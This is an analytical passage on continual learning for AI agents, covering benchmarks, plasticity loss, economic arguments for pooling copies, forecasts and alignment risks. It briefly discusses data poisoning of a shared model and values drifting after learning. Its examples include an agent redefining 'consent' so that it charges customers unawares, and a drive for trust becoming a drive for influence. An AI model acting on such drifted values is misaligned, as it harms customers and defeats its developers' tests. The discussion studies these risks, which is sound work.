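Those experiments used small models, but in *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 301 problems in six areas: a shared codebase, an unfamiliar database, radio signals, clinical studies, furniture sales and poker. The problems in each area share a hidden structure, such as a database's odd column names or an opponent's habit of never folding. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) explains that stringing existing benchmarks together would not have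 worked, because their problems are independent by design and solving one teaches little about the next.

High scores alone don't show learning, since a strong model that learns nothing can beat a weaker one that improves. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once normally and once with its memory wiped before every problem. They defined its gain as

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀),

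where r₁ is the average reward with memory, r₀ the average without it and r_max the highest possible. In the database area, an agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward for a correct answer is the share it leaves unused. Claude Code averaged 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without, so its gain was 0.346 / 0.795, or about 44% of the possible improvement.

Averaged over all six areas, the gains were lower.

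| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarises when full | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves short memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

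Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE and for the notepads in the table, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro a notepad gained 9.4%, compared with 6.2% for full history. Mem0 tied with full history on the same model. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, where the figures differ slightly from the paper's, Mem0 leads full history by 22.4% to 18.9%. Neither lead is larger than the margin of error.

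Memory sometimes made an agent worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won about 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting), compared with 317 when it played each hand without memory. On furniture sales, the same notepad produced the largest gain of any system. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, whose models came out between December 2025 and April 2026, so nobody has published a comparable figure for the models that did the autumn's mathematics.

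### Old puzzles and new ones

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a test that separates remembering a task from getting better at tasks of that kind, which none of these scores does. The learner sees 25 ARC puzzles eight times each, with the same underlying rule but a new grid each time. The penalty is one point for each wrong answer or request for a worked example, and 16 points for failing. Afterwards the researchers freeze the learner and test it on new grids for the old puzzles, then on 100 puzzles it has never seen.

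The table shows how much of this cost each learner saved compared with the same learner starting from nothing.

| Learner | Saved on old puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, keeping its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reusing saved worked examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, saving a program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, with expert advice on what to save | 74% | 7% |
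| Qwen3.5-9B, with weights trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash | 57% | 29% |

Only the trained weights clearly helped with new puzzles. Some of that gain came from learning to use the scaffold, which had hindered the untrained model. Before training, the model solved 18 new puzzles inside the scaffold and 31 in a simpler set-up. After training it solved between 47 and 52, more than in either set-up before training, so it had also improved at the puzzles themselves.

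Some of the notes failed for mundane reasons. GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every puzzle, but its scaffold showed it only six notes at a time and selected them before receiving the next puzzle. The right rule appeared 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned.

### Why the results disagree

Mirtaheri and colleagues found that context worked better than weight updates. Fallah and colleagues found the opposite with CLaaS, their replay system, and Lenton and colleagues later did too, on new puzzles. Much of the disagreement comes from how much each task has in common with the last. An agent that keeps working in one codebase benefits from knowing where things are, which it can learn from a record of past work. A new ARC puzzle has a new rule, so a record of the old rule doesn't help.

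The source of the training signal matters at least as much. In *Continual-ARC*, a stronger model showed the student what to do in the situations the student had reached. When Lenton and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation without a teacher, neither worked. CLaaS had no stronger teacher, but it had written feedback and could reuse each attempt many times. Mirtaheri and colleagues' version of SDPO took three training steps per task and often had only a count of the tests passed to learn from.

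Harrington and colleagues' variant of SDPO trains the model to prefer its higher-scoring answers to its lower-scoring ones, without a teacher that reads feedback. Its results are therefore poor evidence about the method that did so well in CLaaS, even though the names are similar.

### No clear signal of what was right

The payments agent had a developer who told it to store amounts in cents. Most work gives a learner much less to go on.

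The share-price experiment shows how a noisy reward can make reinforcement learning fail. If a phrase in an annual report really precedes a rise 52% of the time, training will penalise the correct reading of it in the other 48% of cases. With 2,500 reports containing the phrase, the standard error is one percentage point, just enough to tell 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence. The model had about 500 reports for each year, and only some of them would contain the phrase. The market was also changing, so older reports might no longer be a guide.

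Even a perfectly reliable verdict may contain no information. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so it learns nothing when all of them fail. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and makes 16 attempts, they will all fail in

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44%

of rounds. Such a learner gets the least help on the hardest tasks, where it has the most to learn.

### Few examples of any one lesson

A language model encounters an important fact many times during pretraining, in different words and contexts, but once deployed it may encounter a lesson only once. Lenton and colleagues tested whether more variety would help by having one model learn from several users, each with 25 different puzzles. With two users, the saving on new puzzles rose from 29% to 40%. With four it was 39%, so the additional variety no longer helped.

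Learners with little evidence tend to overreact to the latest piece of it. In the furniture task, an agent decided that its last forecast for king-size beds in New York had been too high, and forecast about 230 sales a year for the next five years. It then judged this too low and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Asawa points out that a person would have tried something in between. The agent seemed to have lost track of the earlier correction, although its score had barely moved, from 0.945 to 0.936.

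### Interference with old abilities

These systems still risk milder forms of catastrophic forgetting. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent fell from 57.7% to 44.8% on file tasks while SDPO was training it on those same tasks. Memories can also interfere when they are moved to a different setting. In the researchers' tests, transferred experience improved software repair but lowered success on file tasks, whichever setting it came from.

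The usual protection is to keep the model close to its earlier version. This made the altered SDFT stable in the first experiment but slow to learn new facts in the second. A system could avoid this trade-off only by identifying which of its old answers were out of date.

Adapting the model and its scaffold together may help. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) reports that this raised Qwen3-8B's score on ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory, from 38.1 to 60.5 over four stages. In a separate sequence of tasks, the score was 52.4 after training on ScienceWorld and did not change after the agent then learned household tasks and online shopping.

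### Loss of plasticity

In 2024 Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually learned each new one less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. They found this in image recognition and reinforcement learning. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values preserved the networks' ability to learn indefinitely.

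The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks the problem is less serious for language models. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he notes that common training techniques such as weight decay and layer normalisation (which keeps the network's internal activity in a steady range) greatly reduce it. Some researchers also argue that the problem results from artificially sudden switches between tasks.

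*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on a sequence of material, and periodically measured how efficiently they could learn Vietnamese, which was not in the sequence. Models of every size lost some of their ability to learn, and the smaller ones lost it sooner. The loss also appeared when the models trained on a steady mixture of languages, so sudden changes in the training material can't be the whole cause. *FIRE* (2026) reports that the loss grows with the length of pretraining. Resetting the entire network doesn't help, because the lost knowledge outweighs the improved ability to learn.

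The largest of the models that learned Vietnamese was about a thirtieth the size of Qwen3.5-9B, so Lampinen could still be right about much bigger models. Loss of plasticity is also unlikely to explain the weak results so far, because the agents in these comparisons faced at most a few hundred tasks and some never changed their weights. It would matter more for a model that kept training for years.

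### Errors that compound

Mistakes multiply over a long job even when the agent isn't learning. Harrington and colleagues gave agents chains of email tasks in which each step depended on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. A trained Qwen model completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. This is roughly what one would expect if each step succeeded 74% of the time, since 0.74³ is 41%, 0.74⁵ is 22% and 0.74¹⁰ is 5%. (The fit is loose, because the model managed only 60% of single steps.)

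An agent that learns from its own work can also learn from its mistakes as if they were correct. Lenton and colleagues cite an experiment with ARC-style puzzles in which a model kept rewriting its memory, which first improved its performance and then made it worse. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents often kept mistaken early beliefs about a database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

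Self-distillation may spread errors in a less obvious way. On the database tasks, SDPO training made the agent less likely to run a query before answering. Mirtaheri and colleagues suspect the teacher causes this, because it has often just read a successful attempt and so has less need to look anything up. The student would then learn to skip the query without having the information the teacher had. Their hypothesis fits the finding that SDPO increased wrong submissions on the file tasks.

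One defence is to keep only successful attempts in context. This raised success on file tasks from 62.6% to 78.2%, but lowered it slightly on software repair, from 35.6% to 33.4%, perhaps because a failed repair still shows where the relevant code is.

### Did the field work on the wrong problems?

In his May 2026 essay, Lampinen argues that researchers spent too long on interference. They studied networks of a few layers trained on many tasks, where interference is worst. Lampinen and colleagues have proposed that bigger language models learn more in large part because weaker interference lets them retain a rare pattern until the next example arrives.

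Lampinen thinks the real weakness is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, but they learn an entirely new subject less efficiently than one would expect from that much training.

The comparisons mostly support him. Several learners in *Continual-ARC* remembered old puzzles well but were no better at new ones, although all the puzzles draw on the same set of 160 basic operations. One agent in *Continual Learning Bench* had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, and for 28 of them it needed evidence from earlier studies. It had seen useful evidence, but dismissed those groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same estimate. The agent failed to connect the evidence to the groups, with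 no sign that it had forgotten either. Interference still occurs, however, as SDPO's losses on file tasks show.

Lampinen sees two ways forward. Developers might only need to combine existing methods, so that a system writes notes, retrieves them when needed and later distils them into its weights. Or they may have to remove the sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in weights, which has no equivalent in brains. Asawa leans towards a more radical approach, in which developers design a model for continual learning from the start, train it in a single phase and then deploy it with weights that keep changing. He compares today's practice of adding continual learning to models that weren't designed for it to the sunk cost fallacy.

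### Which measures would miss a change in concepts?

Most of these tests could not detect concept refactoring if it happened. *Continual Learning Bench* rewards an agent for needing fewer queries, and the agent can save some queries just by remembering that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases. In Steven Byrnes's terms, that is information, which the agent can store without changing its concepts. The Wikipedia test only checks whether the model gives the right words for a fact.

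Backward transfer looks more promising, because a positive value means later learning improved performance on earlier tasks, as learning linear maps did for the student. But Harrington and colleagues chose three subjects with no obvious structure in common, so even an ideal learner might have found nothing to reorganise. Backward transfer is also an average, so it would be zero if a new idea improved one old skill by ten points while forgetting lowered another by ten.

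The old-puzzle test in *Continual-ARC* can be misleading about whether a model has learned concepts. Saving one program per puzzle gave Qwen3.5-9B its best result there, and that is close to memorising each case separately. The new-puzzle test is much better because a stored answer can't help. But a model could also raise its score on that test by getting better at using the scaffold or by copying a stronger model's habits, without finding a more general idea behind the puzzles it already knew.

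## Why would weak early versions be tempting to scale?

An AI company whose agents learn slowly could hold them back until researchers find a better method, or release them to thousands of customers and hope that the number of agents makes up for the slow learning. Five claims support releasing them: users will pay more for an agent that improves, many copies can pool what they learn, deployment supplies data that rivals lack, more compute can enlarge small gains, and agents that do AI research may improve how they themselves learn.

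No single source makes the whole case for scaling a weak continual learner. The case combines claims from several people, some of whom reject other parts of it. The closest source is *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* by Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), but Patel starts from a learner that already works.

### What an improving agent is worth

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending over a hundred hours on language-model tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the results five out of ten. When he rewrote the models' bad paragraphs and told them why, they began to make good suggestions, but they had lost that understanding of his taste by the next session. He still hires people for this work because they notice their own small mistakes and get better. He compares learning through notes to teaching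 the saxophone by having each beginner play once and then leave written instructions for the next.

Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, wants to build a learner of this kind. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he described a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows very little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Much of the training would happen on the job. Sutskever expects "a strong force to deploy" AI throughout the economy once it can learn jobs quickly, unless regulation prevents this.

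Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks most of the value of AI will come without continual learning. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that Claude Code's users rarely complain that it doesn't know their company. It reads the codebase into its context window and picks up what a new employee might take six months to learn. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, replied that a codebase is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. The payments agent could find out from existing code that the program stores money in cents, but a video editor's sense of what bores an audience may not be written down anywhere. Continual learning is therefore likely to be most valuable in jobs with poor records, where its value is also hardest to measure.

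### Ten thousand slow learners

Suppose an agent needs 1,000 cases to learn something that a person learns from 10. If each sees 10 cases a day, the person needs one day and the agent needs 100. But a company with 10,000 copies of the agent at work collects

10,000 × 10 = 100,000

cases a day. If they all bear on the same lesson and the company can train on them together, it has enough after about 14 minutes.

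Pooling is even more useful for rare problems. The table counts only the time needed to collect the cases and assumes that each copy works at a different company.

| Lesson | Relevant cases a day, across all copies | Time for the pooled agents | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes up in every case | 100,000 | 14 minutes | 1 day |
| Comes up in one case in 1,000 | 100 | 10 days | 1,000 days |
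| Peculiar to one workplace, with ten cases in all | 10, for one day | Never | 1 day |

A person would wait nearly three years to see ten examples of the rare problem, while the copies would together see a thousand in ten days and could then all handle it. This is why Patel wrote in June 2025 that a model able to combine its copies' experience might become superintelligent in practice without a better algorithm.

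The last row shows the limit. Ten cases are enough for the person but only 1% of what the agent needs, and the other 9,999 copies can't help because they never encounter the problem. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. The researcher said AI could easily be trained to do this. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so someone would have to build a separate training process for each laboratory, and more for all the other small judgements in the job.

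Pooling therefore helps more when workplaces have more in common. It might help a little even with lessons specific to one workplace, by teaching all the copies to look for local conventions before they start work. But they would still have to learn each convention from very few examples.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has suggested to Patel that specialised agents could pool what they learn on the job by returning it to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches by distillation. In August 2026 Patel conceded that merging many customers' separately trained weights may be harder than updating one customer's. A company can avoid merging weights by pooling records of the work and training one model on them, as Cursor does with Composer, but it then needs permission to use those records.

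### Data that competitors cannot buy

Developers currently train agents on practice tasks. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem, each in an identical copy of the software, but they can't all practise buying something on Amazon, because the site would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason AI has been slow to master ordinary computer use (*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). Companies can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labour. An agent already in use works on the real site, and Patel says the labs are "throwing away the most valuable data".

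The reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue more broadly, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation, so an agent will always need to adapt to the part it is in. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To create artificial training data for it, a company would first need experts who understood the problem, whereas the drone could generate its own data by flying. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in this argument because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

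If experience is so valuable, a company loses out by delaying a model's release. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it until June. Had the model been able to learn from use, it would have missed a great deal of experience in those four months. A rival with a slightly worse model could have released it earlier and caught up. The rival would also have gained customers who were reluctant to leave. Patel compares switching providers to firing an employee with months of knowledge about the company and training a replacement from scratch.

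Customers will anticipate this and try to avoid it. Patel expects AI companies to respond by offering discounts to customers who allow training on their work, and perhaps by denying their best models to those who refuse.

In December 2025, Patel was less worried that one lab would pull far ahead. He expected other labs to copy the first success quickly, and noted that earlier advantages of this sort, such as data from chat users, had done little to reduce competition. Sutskever also expects several companies to succeed, each specialising in work where it has experience. When Patel objected that one company could put a copy in every job, Sutskever called the argument valid but said his intuition went against it.

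Both positions can be true if learning agents make it hard for competitors to win over a company's existing customers, but don't let one company win all customers. A company might also rush to release a learner even if the advantage turned out to be small, because it couldn't know the size of the advantage in advance and wouldn't want a competitor to find out first.

### Can compute make up for weak learning?

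In the same December essay, Patel suggests that the benefit of deploying more copies may follow a power law. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. To take an invented example, suppose an agent's error rate falls with the number of copies, N, in proportion to

N^(−0.1).

Ten times as many copies would then cut errors by about a fifth, and going from 1,000 copies to a million would halve them. The returns are poor but predictable, so a company could calculate whether another tenfold increase was worth the money. Language-model developers used curves of this shape to justify much larger training runs.

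Patel's power law for deployed copies is only a guess, and he warns against assuming that every kind of training follows a power law. He knows of no well-established public trend for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and he cites Toby Ord's estimate that this training would need about a million times more compute to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. A company can at least measure small gains in live use, as Cursor did when it compared versions of Composer.

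Inefficient learning can also pay for itself because a company trains a model once and uses it many times. Patel estimates that models in training need about a million times as much data as people to learn the same thing. But if a training run costs $1 billion and the model then handles 10 billion sessions, training adds only ten cents to the cost of each. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's June essay, calls this "learn once deploy many". Greenblatt thinks AI is worse than people at learning on the job mostly as a matter of degree. Models need more examples than people and are worse at judging whether they have done something well, but they are improving at both.

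### Do the techniques already exist?

Samuel Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that researchers may already have the methods they need but not have used them on a large enough model. One of his two examples is Titans, a Google design that adds a memory network whose weights change while the model reads. The weights change more when the text is surprising, meaning that the network's error requires a large correction, and the network gradually forgets old material.

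The other example is Hope, from the same group at Google, in which different parts of the network update at different speeds, much as in the two-speed theory of memory. In one experiment, researchers had a model learn two languages with few written sources, Manchu and then Kalamang. A standard model learning from its context window lost much of its Manchu when it started on Kalamang. A model with three levels of memory scored almost as well as if it had learned only one of the languages.

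Knoche notes that adding reinforcement learning sped up AI progress in 2024, and thinks learning in the weights could do the same. But the largest version of Titans tested had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, though some tests used a modified version of an existing model with 8 billion. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the work on Hope, told an investor that it might be enough for continual learning "but I doubt that", according to Transformer. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks Hope probably just makes a model forget a little less. Liu points out that people still have to prepare Hope's training data, whereas a true continual learner would have to work out for itself what to learn from a new experience.

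One of Knoche's readers thinks a lack of suitable training data is holding back continual learning. Models train on books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so even a suitable design has had little chance to learn how to learn. If this is right, that is a strong reason to release a weak learner, because records of its mistakes and corrections would be the training data for a better one.

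### Agents that work on their own learning

A company might also hope that its agents will solve the problem themselves. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, argues this in another reply to Patel's June essay. The co-author expects that once AI can write code better than the best programmers, research will speed up so much that an advance that would otherwise have come in 2032 will arrive within the same year. In the scenario, a company first adds a round of training every week, then every day, using more and more data from agents at work. A better method replaces this clumsy one a few months later.

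Patel finds it "super implausible" that AI researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century. He compares the plan to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. Sutskever also expects diminishing returns from many copies of one researcher, because progress needs people who think differently from one another.

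Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it can learn as efficiently as people do. His reason is a calculation about what would happen if the order were reversed. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. That is

10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

lifetimes of thought. An AI that learned as well as a person for the same amount of computation would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt expects developers to get past this weakness earlier, with many practice tasks and a lot of compute.

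Recent experiments show that AI can improve a model's weights, but this is different from improving how the model learns. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, who let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 maths problems it hadn't seen. It withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

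The 27-billion-weight model started each session from its original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The edits also did not make it better at editing. In Epoch AI's test, models failed to invent a training method as good as SDPO. This is more direct evidence, and it supports Patel's view.

### Forecasts, and what companies had released

Anthropic's staff have been the most optimistic about continual learning. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. That December his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted on the podcast No Priors that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer.

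| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that by 2032 AI learns any office job as easily as a person |
| An author of *AI 2027* | 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years |
| Patel | December 2025 | A first version in 2026, and human-level learning after another 5 to 10 years |
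| Douglas | December 2025 | A satisfying solution in 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A "good chance" of a solution within one or two years |

By early December 2026, Douglas's forecast had almost certainly failed. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (2026) still describes models as static after release, though it calls learning models "only a matter of time". Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from the second half of the year, says continual learning so far is "entirely explicit", meaning it happens in scaffolds and text files. In July, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reported serious weaknesses in every method it tested. The forecast included no test, so Douglas could say that note-taking agents had become satisfying enough, but few people would call the problem solved.

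Patel's forecast of a limited first version was more accurate, although the products came from smaller companies. One is Cursor's Composer, and Inc. Russia describes another, a public platform from the start-up Trajectory. Customers connect an open model to their own software and collect data on how well the model works, and the platform then retrains it automatically. Trajectory has 18 employees and recently raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. The leading labs do not appear to have released a model whose weights learn from each customer's work.

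The deadline for Amodei's forecast is February 2028. His other claim, that AI can get most of the way without continual learning, has held up well, at least in mathematics. This weakens the case for scaling early versions, because a company with limited compute could use it for a stronger frozen model instead.

### The cost of separate weights

If learning about one customer changes all of a model's weights, that customer needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive to run. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. When many people use the same weights, the chip can read them once and produce a token for each person. Patel estimates that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 is most efficient when it produces more than 2,400 texts at once. Someone with a private copy, producing one text at a time, might use over 100 times as much computing capacity for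 each token.

The 10,000 agents in the earlier example could fill about four such batches if they shared one set of weights. If each agent had its own weights, the saving from batching would be lost entirely. A large company with thousands of agents running at once could afford its own model, but a small firm probably couldn't.

Adapters avoid much of this cost because customers can share the main model and add only a few weights of their own. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can correct the recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Knoche expects the first uses to be updates, such as recent news, that a company prepares offline and shares among many people. He thinks some companies would also pay for a private model trained on their code, documents and internal messages, since one senior engineer can cost over $200,000 a year.

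Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) recommends many small specialist models instead of one general model. A model that handles only insurance claims has less to forget, so it can learn more freely than one that has to stay good at everything. Baseten sells the infrastructure for running such models and expects companies to use thousands of them, with another program choosing one for each job. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) reports that a model with 8 billion weights and a suitable add-on can match one with 109 billion on particular tasks.

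Specialised models suit tasks with thousands of similar examples, and Baseten considers continual learning for such tasks essentially solved. An AI employee is harder to build, because its manager may give an instruction once and expect the AI to follow it from then on. Specialisation alone doesn't make a model learn from one example, and it reduces what agents in different fields can learn from one another, which was part of the appeal of pooling.

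### Leaked secrets and planted lessons

Pooling provides more data but also creates risks. Aubakirova and Bornstein, who work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, are enthusiastic about continual learning but warn that private information is much harder to filter out of a model's weights than out of notes. Two competing law firms might both want a better legal assistant, but neither would want its clients' affairs to influence the advice the other receives.

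A malicious customer could also plant a harmful lesson in the shared model. In the earlier example, one bad workplace out of 10,000 supplies only 0.01% of the cases, but that may be enough. Goedecke cites research from Anthropic suggesting that a small amount of poisoned data can affect a model. A company can limit the damage by keeping each customer's learning separate, but it then loses the advantage of pooling lessons from many customers. Continual learning also creates safety risks, because the model changes after its developer has tested it.

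### Long contexts and frequent releases

*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues that companies can get nearly all the benefit of continual learning without changing a deployed model's weights. After each task, the agent writes short memories that stay in its context window and longer documents that it can look up. Every few months the developer releases a better model, which inherits these notes.

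The essay gives an example with a context window of one million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the rest lasts

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

The next model then inherits the memories and compresses them, which might make room for another 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day instead of 10,000, the same space would last 500 days.

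This plan depends on good notes, which models don't yet write reliably. The essay proposes training them to do so. After a task, the model would write notes for a fresh copy of itself, which would then attempt other tasks. Training would reward notes that improved the combined score. Most of the new tasks would resemble the original, but about a tenth would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes.

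Longer context windows would help too. Amodei calls them an engineering problem, because developers have to train models on longer texts and find enough memory to run them. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. That rate doesn't seem to have lasted for the longest windows. The largest window that *Transformer* reported in January 2026 was still that of Google's old Gemini 1.5 Pro, which held about two million tokens. Models also get worse as their windows fill, and Amodei thinks this is partly because developers train them on shorter texts.

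Others think ordinary progress will be enough. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects continued scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that even models that stayed near their January 2026 level, without continual learning, would transform the world.

nathom calls monthly retraining "only a bandaid", because it improves a model's general understanding without helping it keep track of its own situation. That is a fair criticism of retraining alone, but notes can supply much of the missing information. With frequent enough releases, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out, the combination would be very close to continual learning.

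That leaves knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Patel's saxophone players have this problem, and Aubakirova and Bornstein cite the visual texture that distinguishes a tumour from harmless tissue in a scan. A model can learn this kind of knowledge in its weights if there are enough examples, and a hospital network could pool thousands of scans. The biologist's slides are harder, because the difference between a macrophage and a lookalike may be too subtle to describe in a note, and one laboratory may have too few slides to train on.

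## What happens to a model's values and its safety tests when it keeps learning?

The company that runs the payments agent also wants it to follow rules of conduct, such as never charging customers without their consent. The agent has to apply that rule using its own concepts of a charge, a customer and consent. If continual learning reorganises those concepts, the rule can come to mean something different to the agent, even though its wording hasn't changed.

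### The same rule with a different concept

Suppose the agent starts with two clear cases: a customer who clicks "approve" has consented, and one who writes to refuse has not. Over the next year, it handles renewals, free trials and price rises, which don't clearly match either case. The agent could group all these cases under one general idea of consent in at least two ways.

| Case | Consent means "the customer hasn't objected" | Consent means "the customer would agree if they understood the charge" |
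|---|---|---|
| The customer approves a clear price | Consent | Consent |
| The customer writes to refuse | No consent | No consent |
| A subscription renews after the customer has plainly forgotten it | Consent | No consent |
| The price rises, with notice only on page 40 of the new terms | Consent | No consent |

Both concepts are simpler than a growing list of cases and give the old answers in the first two rows, as concept refactoring should. But an agent with the first concept would take money that an agent with the second would leave alone. A tester who used only the first two cases couldn't tell the agents apart, and both agents could honestly report that they still follow the rule.

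No published study appears to have observed this in a deployed model. The reasons to take it seriously are arguments about how values work and experiments in which a small amount of learning changed a model's behaviour in areas the learning didn't cover.

### Value systematization

In *Value systematization*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo defines values as concepts that an agent considers desirable for their own sake. Value systematization is the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

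Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. This one value explains many of their earlier intuitions and resolves conflicts between them. It also commits utilitarians to some conclusions that most people reject.

Ngo thinks the main limit on how far an agent simplifies its values is conservatism, meaning its tendency to preserve the values and goals it already has. This is because values don't have to fit data as scientific theories do. An agent that strongly preferred simplicity could end up with values very different from those it started with.

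Ngo expects advanced AI systems to begin with a mixture of values, most of them acceptable to people. The outcome would depend on which of these values the systems combined. Obedience and human morality might combine into "doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting". A wish to appear trustworthy and form emotional connections with people might become a wish to gain influence over them. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for a very capable AI to acquire broad goals that conflict with human ones.

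The change could be less drastic for two reasons. People systematize their morals but rarely their taste in food, so the tendency to systematize may be weak in most areas. Training also changes a network's weights in small steps, which favours the values already there. Ngo describes an opposite process too, value concretization, in which a broad value becomes narrower. For example, an AI that valued acquiring resources might come to value only money if money was the only resource in its training. Ngo sums up value systematization as "grokking values", but the network that replaced memorised sums with a rule is evidence of this process only in arithmetic.

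In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues expect reflection to trigger changes in a model's values. An agent may find that being helpful conflicts with being honest and have to rank them, or it may meet a situation that its instructions didn't anticipate. A discovery about the world can also change what an agent values. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity is just psychological continuity, and concluded that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while ignoring other people's.

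A continual learner can keep any conclusion it reaches by reflecting on its goals, and perhaps share it with other copies of itself. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers disagree about how likely such reflection is. One objection is that an agent might constantly question its methods but never its highest goals. They reply that working out how to reach a goal often means asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so the agent will already have a habit of questioning goals. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the agent would question its highest goals too.

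### How a new belief can redirect an old goal

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025), the AI safety researcher Seth Herd argues that an agent can keep all its values and still behave differently because it has learned something. He compares this to a child who already cares about animals and becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killing them.

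Herd's example for an AI is the concept of people. A model may have learned to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If it concludes while working that some animals or AI systems count as people, and stores that conclusion, all three values then apply to them too. Most of what an agent learns is more mundane, such as which folder holds a company's reports. But Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate the lessons that change an agent's priorities from the ones that make it useful.

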